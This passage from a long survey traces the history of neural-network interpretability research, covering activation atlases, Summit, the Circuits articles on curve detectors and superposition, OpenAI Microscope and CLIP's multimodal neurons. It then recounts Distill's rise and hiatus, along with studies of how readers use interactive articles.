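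Distances between points that are far apart are much less reliable. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and a set of earlier evaluations. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, densities or how well classes separate. The problem with densities affects the size of the pictures in an atlas, because size reflects how many activations fall in a cell, and that number depends partly on how UMAP spread them out.

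For t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give a mathematical reason for caution. The method turns the distance d(i, j) between two points into the probability that point i picks point j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σ²), summed over all points k other than i,

where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around i. The layout depends on the data only through these probabilities. Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so it changes nothing. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, which puts the other cluster three times as far away. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, so the other cluster is now only about 4% further away than a point's own neighbours. Yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same map, with the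 same wide gap.

The proof applies directly to the class atlases, but it does not cover UMAP. In a class atlas, the gap between two groups of pictures is very weak evidence of how differently the network represents them. Bergam and colleagues also disagree with part of Jeon and colleagues' advice. They prove that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A class atlas could hide a rare but important activation in the same way.

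A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbourhood structures, keeping neighbours close and all other points far away takes more dimensions as the number of points grows. Two dimensions are therefore not enough in general, though real data may be simpler than a typical structure.

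Caution matters most for the paths that the researchers traced across the atlas, such as one from water through beaches to cliffs and another from a single person to a crowd. The researchers wrote that they had constructed these paths afterwards on the flat map and did not know how the paths ran in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false trajectories among the known artefacts of both methods, and shows interactively where a map distorts distances. Another precaution is to use other means to test what the map suggests, as *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends and as the baseball experiment did.

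Fixed reference points can also make the layout more stable. *Ptolemy* (2026), which maps data analyses, uses a version of UMAP that ties the layout to a set of such points, so the same analysis always lands in the same place. *Ptolemy* still warns that a picture's absolute position, such as the top left, has no meaning.

### Summit

Hohman, Park and colleagues at Georgia Tech built *Summit* (2019) to show the connections that an atlas leaves out. They used the same network and Lucid's feature images. They objected that existing overviews ignored the connections between layers, relied on random samples or took too much computation. Summit uses the whole ImageNet training set and draws an "attribution graph" for each category, with one row of feature images for each of the nine modules and lines between the channels that influence one another most.

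The system first records which channels fire most strongly in each photograph and counts how often each one appears for a category. It then estimates how channels influence one another. A channel's activation map is a sum of contributions from the channels in the layer below, so the system calculates each contribution separately and tallies the five with the highest peak values. Finally, a version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, uses both sets of counts to select the channels for the graph. Computing all 1,000 graphs took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

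The best-known finding concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its graph contain detectors for fingers, hands and people, and fish detectors do not appear until mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then checked the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph consisted mainly of detectors for stripes and quills, with none for people.

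This comparison is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than the baseball patches. Summit records which channels are active and which channels they feed, but not their effect on the "tench" logit. Hand detectors would fire on photographs of hands whether or not the network relied on those detectors, and the researchers did not test that reliance by adding or removing hands.

Summit also maps the 1,000 categories at each layer, and partly solves the atlas's alignment problem by using each layer's positions as the starting point for the next. Users can therefore watch "horsecart" start near machines such as the snowplough, move towards animals such as the ox in the middle layers, and then return to the machines. Hohman and colleagues showed the system to researchers in industry and government laboratories, but had only planned long-term studies of its use.

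### A palette of concepts

Carter and colleagues also suggested uses unrelated to explaining a classifier. Following the 2017 essay by Carter and Nielsen, they proposed that people could use a network's representations as tools. A painter might dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint with it, using "a palette of concepts rather than colors". The program would collect the chosen activations in a grid and optimize an image to match them. People might also search a collection of photographs by pointing at part of an atlas, which could help with visual qualities that are hard to put into words. An atlas made from an unfamiliar set of photographs could summarize what they contain. The article does not include a working version of the paint tool.

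The atlas reached an audience outside research. Ars Electronica, an arts organization in Austria, presents it as an exhibit that lets people observe how a network recognizes things. According to the exhibit's description, visitors will also see how forms, colours and patterns combine to identify an object. The fireboat example gives some idea of this, but the atlas's makers say that an atlas mostly hides how activations combine.

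### Atlases of tissue and brains

Researchers have since applied the method to scientific images, where people want to know whether a model's categories match those of experts. (Others have mapped the features inside language models.) In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues made atlases of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE and averaged the activations in each cell, as in a class atlas, but optimized each picture to match the average activations in strength as well as direction. After inspecting all 24 layers of one model, they chose layer 14, because earlier layers mostly showed simple textures and later ones were too fragmented.

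Four pathologists then named the tissue or cancer in each picture. The researchers measured their agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For nine types of bowel tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas pictures, which are based on averages of real activations, and 0.31 on pictures optimized for a category's logit. For cancers, kappa on the atlas pictures ranged from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for the most detailed set of types.

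Gustav and colleagues think the figures are low because the cancers really do look alike. Their evidence is that the pathologists also agreed less on real images of these cancers. Their explanation is plausible, but experts can agree about a picture that misrepresents what the model uses. They accept this, describe the atlases as exploratory summaries, and do not claim that the atlases explain how the model decides.

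Brain researchers have run into a different problem. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), a self-described cautionary tale, used several methods to project a network's activations for brain scans onto a plane. One method separated the clinical groups almost perfectly, probably because it used the patients' clinical labels to make the projection.

*CytoNet* (2025) presents a model of the cellular structure of the human cerebral cortex and maps the model's features onto the cortex itself rather than an invented layout. The paper reduces the features to a few components shared by all 14 brains in the study, then colours each sampled location by its component scores. Points that are close on the map are therefore close in the brain, and the common colour scale lets readers compare brains.

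## 2020 to 2021: The Circuits articles and interpretability as a natural science

The atlases of 2019 show which combinations of features are common in a layer, but not how the network computes them. In March 2020 Olah, Carter and four colleagues, all at OpenAI by then, began Circuits, a series of Distill articles on that question. In the first article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that most work on interpretability looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying single neurons and even single weights instead, for thousands of hours if necessary. They had in mind the microscope, which gave biologists a new thing to study, the cell.

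The Circuits articles count each channel in InceptionV1 as one neuron, which gives about 10,000 neurons. Distill invited researchers to examine these neurons one at a time. It asked for short articles, each on one circuit or a small family of features, with comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and described the results as early exploratory research.

### Three claims

In 1839 Theodor Schwann published three claims about cells. Biologists still accept versions of the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues wanted to state their own position as boldly, at the risk of a similar mistake:

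1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weighted connections between them.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

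The Circuits team had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers, along with a less obvious family they named high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature, so it is a small example of people learning a concept from a network, as Carter and Nielsen had hoped in 2017.

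If the third claim is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and years of work on a classifier from 2014 would carry over to its successors. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important networks to study and hope that developers stop replacing them every year.

### Seven lines of evidence for a curve detector

Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some thought that networks respond mainly to texture, others that neurons which look meaningful usually turn out not to be. Olah and colleagues therefore chose a test case halfway between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces. Several neurons in mixed3b seem to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The essay gives seven arguments that they really do detect curves:

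1. Feature images optimized for these neurons show curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. The neurons respond to computer-drawn curves as predicted, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
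5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that take input from it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A researcher who sets all the weights by hand, following that procedure, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 of mixed3b are of clocks, so photographs alone might suggest a clock detector. Drawn curves help rule this out, because the neuron responds to them even though they contain no clocks.

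In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the tests that do not depend on weights. They expected to spend a week on this family of ten neurons but spent months. For one experiment, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had fired for each. Nearly all the patches that made the neuron fire strongly were curves. But it fires for about 11% of patches, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches that made it fire weakly.

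How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations. The researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs to get its contribution to the neuron's average output. An activation of 100 that occurs 1% of the time counts for 1, and an activation of 5 that occurs 10% of the time counts for 0.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output.

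The researchers put the remaining 45% down to noise and labelling errors, because attribution revealed faint curves in many of the patches that Cammarata had called unrelated. He had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. They suggest that the neuron detects curves better than a person can. This may be right, but if a patch without a visible curve counts as a curve that the labeller missed, hardly any photograph could be evidence against the hypothesis.

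The drawings are better evidence because the person who draws a curve knows it is there. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. But the detectors are also fragile, since changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes altered the response by several standard deviations.

The claim that the family covers every orientation was slightly too strong. *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in the gaps. These features are directions rather than single neurons, so the finding corrects the account of the neurons but agrees with the first claim, which is about directions.

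### Reading a grid of weights

The fifth argument was new. Until then, researchers had mostly visualized weights only in a network's first layer. A weight deeper in the network connects one numbered channel to another, and researchers can't interpret it without knowing what the two channels detect, which feature images show them.

A curve detector in mixed3b takes input from a 5-by-5 patch of positions in the layer below, so 25 weights connect it to a cruder detector there for the same orientation. When these weights are laid out as a grid, the positive ones form a curve, and those around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer curve. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same curve are negative.

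Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five positions along the curve have a weight of 0.4 and the rest have 0. If the earlier detector fires at 1.0 in all five positions, it contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If the image contains only a fragment covering two positions, it contributes 0.8. If the curve bends the other way, the opposite detector fires instead and, with weights of −0.4, contributes −2.0. ReLU turns a negative total into zero. When the researchers compared curve detectors for different orientations, they found that the pattern of weights rotates with the curve.

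This reading is incomplete because the layer below has 256 channels, which gives each such neuron 256 grids and 6,400 weights, and researchers look mainly at the largest. The researchers also had to calculate the grids, since the network doesn't store them directly. InceptionV1 first reduces the 256 channels to a smaller number, so the researchers multiplied the weights of the two steps together, ignoring a ReLU between them.

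The seventh argument comes from a test of whether the omissions matter. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand and showed it drawings of curves in many sizes and orientations. Its responses were close to InceptionV1's, so the parts they had understood were enough to produce most of the behaviour.

*Zoom In* also describes a larger circuit, for dog heads, which spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, since the network could have detected dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They had not yet tested this account by editing the weights, so it is less well supported than the account of curves.

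### Cars among the dogs

A third circuit in the essay is a problem for the whole project. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars, using wheel detectors at the bottom of its patch and window detectors at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it explains polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

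They thought that superposition saves neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for a vastly larger number that are nearly at right angles. A small invented example shows how it can work. Neuron A detects dogs facing left and neuron B detects dogs facing right, and a car excites both at 0.7. Three neurons in the next layer calculate A − B, B − A and A + B − 1, with negative results set to zero:

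| Image | A | B | Left dog: A − B | Right dog: B − A | Car: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons represent three features, two for dogs and one for cars, and the next layer can distinguish them as long as only one is present. When both dog features are present in the same place, the next layer detects a car. In InceptionV1, the arrangement depends on cars and dogs rarely appearing together in photographs.

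Superposition makes weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. The essay expressed the hope that researchers could "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that do not mix them. Finding the features did not entirely remove the difficulty. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe weights between features that are side effects of superposition. They consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than on one example. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope.

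### Three ways to judge interpretability research

Near its end, *Zoom In* discusses how to tell good work from bad, a question Carter and Nielsen had left open in 2017. Olah and colleagues draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished fields with a shared framework from fields without one. Researchers who lack a shared framework disagree about what to study, how to study it and what counts as a result, and they struggle to make progress. *Zoom In* says that interpretability looked very much like a field in this state.

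"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes two standards that researchers had taken from neighbouring fields. Researchers with a deep learning background tended to want a benchmark, a test that scores and ranks interpretability methods. Those with a background in human-computer interaction might prefer user studies, which measure what people can do with an explanation. Both standards measure how useful a method is.

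Olah and colleagues propose a third standard, taken from natural science. Researchers should study a network as they would an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. Olah and colleagues suspect that such claims are uncommon because it is so hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a whole network. A circuit is small enough to make these claims about. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and if the circuit is very small, they can derive the prediction mathematically.

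The sanity checks of 2018 had shown that an attractive saliency map can persuade people even when it has little to do with what the network learned. A prediction about edited weights is a better test because it fails if the explanation is wrong, however good the picture looks. The standard also gave a reason to publish a long study of ten neurons, even though such a study would not have improved any benchmark score.

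The essay acknowledges as a drawback that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour. It expresses the hope that, with enough effort, people could break the large claims into small ones, and that circuits might then serve as a foundation for the rest of interpretability. Nobody had done this for a complete model, and the months spent on ten neurons give some idea of the work involved.

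Another, less discussed drawback of the standard is that it tests whether a statement about the network is true, not whether anyone else can understand or use it. Only a study of people can establish that. In the Circuits articles, the person who interprets the display is usually one of its designers. *Curve Detectors* admits that reading feature images "is a bit of a skill" and may disorient newcomers. At about this time, others began to run user studies, which could test whether newcomers can learn the skill.

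The essay does not reject user studies, and the two kinds of test suit different purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places mechanistic interpretability in the second group. The Distill interfaces of 2017 to 2019 were meant for both audiences. Carter and Nielsen wrote about artists and font designers, and the atlas was eventually shown in an exhibition.

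Olah had first presented these ideas to visualization researchers, in his keynote at VISxAI (2019) in Vancouver on 21 October 2019. The workshop's organizers were looking for visual explanations of how AI works. His abstract began with the role that new visualizations had played in scientific transitions, so he still saw a place for designers' work. But if a display is like a microscope, scientists judge it by what they discover with it, and it only needs to suit them.

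### Microscope and the weight diagrams

The group kept building interfaces, now mostly as tools for its own research. The largest was OpenAI Microscope, a public website with feature images for every neuron in the significant layers of several vision models. According to OpenAI, computing such images can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and doing it in advance cut the time needed to investigate a neuron from minutes to seconds. OpenAI said this speed played an essential part in discovering features such as the high-low frequency detectors.

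Every neuron also had its own web address. A researcher could write that neuron 447 of mixed4c detects cars, using a wheel detector (373) and a window detector (237) in mixed4b, and a sceptic could open all three and check. This suits the third standard, since a claim is easier to refute when everybody can look at the same neuron. The links also identified which of the several versions of InceptionV1 in circulation a researcher meant.

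In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain the diagrams used throughout the series. They compare a network's weights to a compiled program that has lost its original variable names. Feature images work as automatic replacements for those names. Like a variable name, a feature image can be incomplete as long as it helps the researcher keep track of the neuron.

Several diagrams adapt the 2018 displays to show weights instead of activations. The activation grid becomes a set of pictures, one for each position in a neuron's patch. For the car neuron, these show windows above wheels. The neuron groups become groups of weights. The connections into six high-low frequency detectors reduce largely to two groups, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, and each detector arranges the two groups differently.

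Voss and colleagues also explain when the diagrams mislead. To connect neurons two layers apart, they multiply the weights along the way and ignore the ReLUs. A boundary detector responds to a change from smooth to detailed in either direction. In simplified form, with x and y as the amount of detail on the two sides, it calculates

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

If x is 3 and y is 1, the result is 2, and swapping the sides gives 2 again. Without the ReLUs, the expression is (x − y) + (y − x), which is always 0. The diagram then seems to show that detail has no effect on the boundary detector, even though detail is one of the main things that excite it.

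### Blinding a game player

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which was not part of the Circuits series, provided the clearest test by editing weights. It studied a different kind of model, a network that had learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates its chance of success.

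Their interface plays back a game and colours the parts of each frame that raise or lower this estimate. It builds on the neuron groups of 2018, but factorizes attributions, calculated with Integrated Gradients, instead of activations. Beyond the first layer of this network, feature visualization produced only clouds of colour, so the researchers labelled the groups with patches from real frames. They identified one group with buzzsaws, one with coins and others with moving enemies.

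They then removed the buzzsaw feature. If v is its direction and a is the list of activations at one position, they changed the next layer's weights so that it receives

a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v,

which is a with everything along v taken out. They tested the original and the edited network on 10,000 levels each:

| Cause of failure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% |
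| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% |

The edit had the effect the researchers expected from the display and did not measurably change the network's other abilities. A user who had misread the buzzsaw group could hardly have produced this result. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed because of them on 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network did. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not show.

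### The Spider-Man neuron

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), applied the same tools to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its best-known finding is a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. These images share an idea rather than a shape or texture. Petrov and Goh discovered the neuron by looking through dataset examples. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, compares it to a human neuron that responds to photographs, sketches and the name of the actress Halle Berry.

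The finding shows how hard it can be to tell a polysemantic neuron from one with a single abstract meaning. A spider and a man in a red suit look as unrelated as a cat and a car, but a viewer who knows Spider-Man comics will connect them. OpenAI added every neuron of this version of CLIP to Microscope so that others could judge for themselves. It also warned that a list of neurons does not fully describe the model. For example, CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron.

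### A philosophical defence

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook use the Distill work as their main example of how to explain AI systems. They argue that most research on explanation follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, using different methods for different users and situations. One method may show which inputs mattered for a decision, while another may show what a rejected applicant could change. In their view, no collection of such answers explains how the system works as a whole, which people need to know to predict what it will do in new situations.

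They recommend the strategies biologists use to find mechanisms. Researchers break a capacity into simpler ones, locate each in some part of the system, and then try to rebuild the capacity from the parts. The curve articles took all three steps, including the last, with a hand-built network. Their example of the practical value is CLIP, which can classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone". They argue that neurons which respond to both text and images make this error easy to explain and predict. *Multimodal Neurons* credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read, which suggests that the neurons were not the only route to the discovery.

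Kästner and Crook base much of their confidence on the hand-built curve detectors, which they call a severe test, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the results and, if it were false, would very probably have fitted them less well.

The test is arguably less severe than they say, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a neuron fires when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. It might combine "A without B" with "B without A", or it might detect "A or B" and subtract "both". The outputs are identical, so a hand-built copy would match the original perfectly even if it used the wrong mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour.

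There is a good reply to this objection in the case of the curve detectors. The researchers read the mechanism from the weights, rather than guessing it from the behaviour, and then checked that it was sufficient. Together, these steps rule out most rival explanations. The reply is weaker wherever superposition makes the weights hard to read. Kästner and Crook themselves describe the case as a proof of principle. The mechanism they discuss lies in the first five layers of a 2014 image classifier, while their safety argument is about predicting what whole systems will do.

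## 2017 to 2021: Interactive articles and the end of Distill as a journal

Nearly all the interpretability work described so far appeared in Distill, and much of it needed a journal that published web pages. The semantic dictionary, for example, changes as the reader moves the mouse, which a PDF does not allow. Distill's editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Their reasons mostly concern running a journal, but they also bear on whether interactive figures are worth the effort of making them.

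### A journal for work that did not fit in a PDF

Distill ran informally from 2016, and Olah and Carter launched it as a journal on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In *Distill*, their announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that notations, analogies and explanations were central to science rather than a side project.

Olah told visitors to his blog, colah (2017), that people had read its articles more than two million times, and that he would now put his effort into Distill. His articles already had readers, but this kind of work lacked academic standing. According to the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, researchers who made something unusual often got no credit for it unless they also wrote a conventional paper about it. Distill therefore offered peer review, a permanent identifier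 for each article and a listing in Google Scholar.

Distill published new research, explanations of existing research, and a few essays. The early articles let readers try different settings for t-SNE or watch the activations of a network that generates handwriting. *Distill Update 2018*, the editors' review of their first year, reported that the journal had published only 12 papers by August 2018. These had reached more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations each.

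### Research debt

Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017) set out the reasoning behind the journal in *Research Debt*. Newcomers to a field have to work through everything that came before them, and they thought much of the difficulty was avoidable, though most people accept it as natural. They called it a debt, by analogy with software that programmers write quickly and others later have to spend extra time on.

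The argument rests on who does the work. An author spends some effort a on explaining an idea, and each of N readers spends some effort b on understanding it, so the total is roughly

a + bN.

Extra work on an explanation can save more time than it takes, because every reader benefits. If an author spends an extra 100 hours on an article and saves each of 10,000 readers three minutes, the readers save 500 hours in total. Olah and Carter also considered a group of N people who all need to understand one another's work. Each member writes one explanation but has to read N − 1 of them, so the reading grows with the group until people give up and specialize, and the field fragments.

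They thought fixing this took more than a good editor polishing the prose, because a good explanation often changes the idea by finding a better notation or picture for it. They described this as improving "the user interfaces for ideas". Such work can take as much skill as the original discovery. In their experience many people wanted to do it, but it offered no career path because colleagues did not count it as a research contribution.

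The arithmetic is convincing, but the essay doesn't measure the debt. It also treats the reader's effort purely as a burden, though some of that effort may be how people learn. That possibility comes up again in one of the experiments below.

### What a reader does with one figure

The editors' favourite example was Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), which explains a common way of speeding up training. Ordinary gradient descent changes a model's weights w by repeatedly taking a step against the gradient of the error. The step size α is hard to choose when the error forms a long valley, steep across and nearly flat along its length. Goh analysed the simplest case, a quadratic function, where one can split the error into independent components. If λ is the curvature in a component's direction, each step multiplies that component by

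1 − αλ.

One of his figures has three components, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. It plots how much each contributes to the remaining error as the steps go by. The reader drags a slider to change α, and the plot responds. A later version adds momentum, which gives the procedure a memory z of earlier gradients:

z ← βz + gradient, then w ← w − αz.

The reader now has two sliders, one for α and one for β, which sets how long the memory lasts. The formulas in the article give these factors, ignoring signs, by which each component shrinks or grows per step in the long run:

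| Setting | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum, α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No momentum, α = 1.98 (best) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| No momentum, α = 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Momentum, α = 3.31, β = 0.67 (best) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Without momentum, the same step size α has to work for both the steepest direction and the flattest. A larger α speeds up progress in the flattest direction a little, but eventually it makes the steepest direction overshoot, and above 2 the error there grows. At the best α, 37% of the error in the flattest direction remains after 50 steps, compared with less than 0.1% with momentum. The reader also sees that momentum makes the error ripple as it shrinks instead of falling smoothly.

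The static table above conveys most of this. The sliders add the settings in between and let readers test their predictions. Building the figure also helped Goh, whether or not readers use the sliders. The editors reported in 2018 that it had exposed gaps in his own thinking, because momentum evened out the differences between components in ways he had not expected.

Goh thanked Carter for completely redesigning many of his interactive figures and Olah for comments on everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. An anonymous reviewer found two serious errors.

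### Whether readers operate the figures

The fullest case for the format is a survey of sixty interactive articles that Matthew Conlen wrote with Fred Hohman and others. It appeared in Distill in 2020 and became a chapter of Conlen's dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021). The survey connects the techniques these articles use with research on learning. Interactive articles can animate data, let readers experiment with a simulation, have them guess a trend before seeing it, adapt a story to their home town, or hide details until they want them. Hohman told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that these techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention".

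Much of the research behind such claims comes from classrooms and laboratories, where somebody has asked people to pay attention. Conlen, Alex Kale and Jeffrey Heer wanted to know what happens on the open web, so they recorded how readers scrolled through three articles and used their controls. The articles were not from Distill, although the one on dimensionality reduction, which covers methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, is close to Distill's usual subjects. The last three columns describe desktop readers:

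| Article | Recorded visits | Median time | Reached the end | Use of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythm | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm |
| Dimensionality reduction | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 76% | Median use of the slider: zero |
| Tuning a guitar | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings |

These results are less discouraging than they might look. Most readers of the rhythm article used its figures, a median of 16 times, though some of this use was probably accidental because the rhythms played when the mouse passed over them. The guitar's strings worked the same way, but almost a quarter of readers tuned all six, which takes deliberate effort.

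The slider in the article on dimensionality reduction rearranged a set of artworks on a plane so that readers could compare arrangements. But only about 5% of readers alternated between moving the slider and looking at individual artworks. Those who used the slider tended to drag it all the way to the other end. One of the article's authors had said beforehand that such a pattern would suggest the article should have had a button instead.

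Conlen concluded that readers will use a figure that is central to the story but may never see content they have to click to reveal. In the same article, 41% of the readers who reached the end never opened the descriptions of the other algorithms. Distill similarly found that only about 3% of the readers of articles with links to runnable code opened it, though that was still more than 6,000 people.

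This is a warning for the kind of interface described in earlier sections, because the semantic dictionary and the channel display reveal most of their contents only when the user points at something. A researcher investigating a model has a reason to do that, but a casual reader may see only the opening view.

### Whether they learn more

Experiments can measure what people learned, which logs cannot, but the few on related tools give mixed results. *exploRNN* (2020) compared an interactive explanation of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, with the same text on its own. The interactive group showed signs of deeper understanding, but the text group was better at recalling terms. People also rated the material as about 13% less difficult in the interactive version.

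The researchers suggested that the text group might have worked harder because the material seemed harder, and that the step-by-step interface might have given people an illusion of knowing. If so, making an explanation easier does not always reduce research debt. They did not test these explanations.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reported a more favourable result for an interface that lets readers of a mathematical proof see each step worked out on examples. Its users answered questions about the proof more correctly and in more detail than people using a baseline question-answering tool, and an instructor more often preferred their descriptions of the proof. They called up 10.8 examples on average, while the baseline group asked 2.8 questions. The researchers thought the speed of interaction might explain the difference, and they could not rule out the novelty of the interface.

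Other evaluations rely on participants' opinions. Participants rated *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), an interactive explanation of an image generator, 4.18 on average for explaining how prompts guide the image, compared with 3.55 for a blog post. But people may well prefer a tool that teaches them no more than the alternative, as the recall result from exploRNN suggests.

Together, these studies support interactive figures for readers who work through them. They do not show that adding the figures helps the typical visitor learn more, because that visitor leaves within two minutes.

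### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become permanent, and it did. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021). It begins by explaining that Olah and Carter founded the journal on the theory that more people would produce interactive work if they could get academic credit for it by publishing in a real journal.

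After four years the editors no longer believed this. They thought open-minded institutions would take good work seriously wherever it appeared, and a journal like Distill would not persuade conservative ones to do so. They also thought authors were held back mainly by the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, rather than by the lack of a venue. The editors gave no data for either judgement, but they had seen more of these articles in preparation than almost anyone.

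Distill warned authors that an outstanding article often took them more than 100 hours. Volunteer editors, who also had regular jobs, spent another 50 hours or more on the diagrams, writing and structure of some early articles. They compared this work to writing a short article themselves. Much of their advice came too late, because the foundations of the articles were already in place when authors submitted them.

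Mentoring also conflicted with judging. An editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have kept the editor from deciding independently.

Critics also accused the journal of promoting its own editors. The accusation was easy to make because Olah or Carter was an author of three of the five papers listed in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, including *Feature Visualization*. Distill appointed outside editors for such papers, but it still held back several of its editors' articles that it considered valuable, because it worried about how publishing them would look. The editors replied that few people had both the skills and the enthusiasm for this work, so the same people ended up editing and writing. That is a reasonable explanation, but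 it also means that the journal had not created the wider community it was meant to serve.

Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed goals that conflicted and standards they could not meet. By the end, their reviews had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's. They preferred to stop rather than continue at a lower standard.

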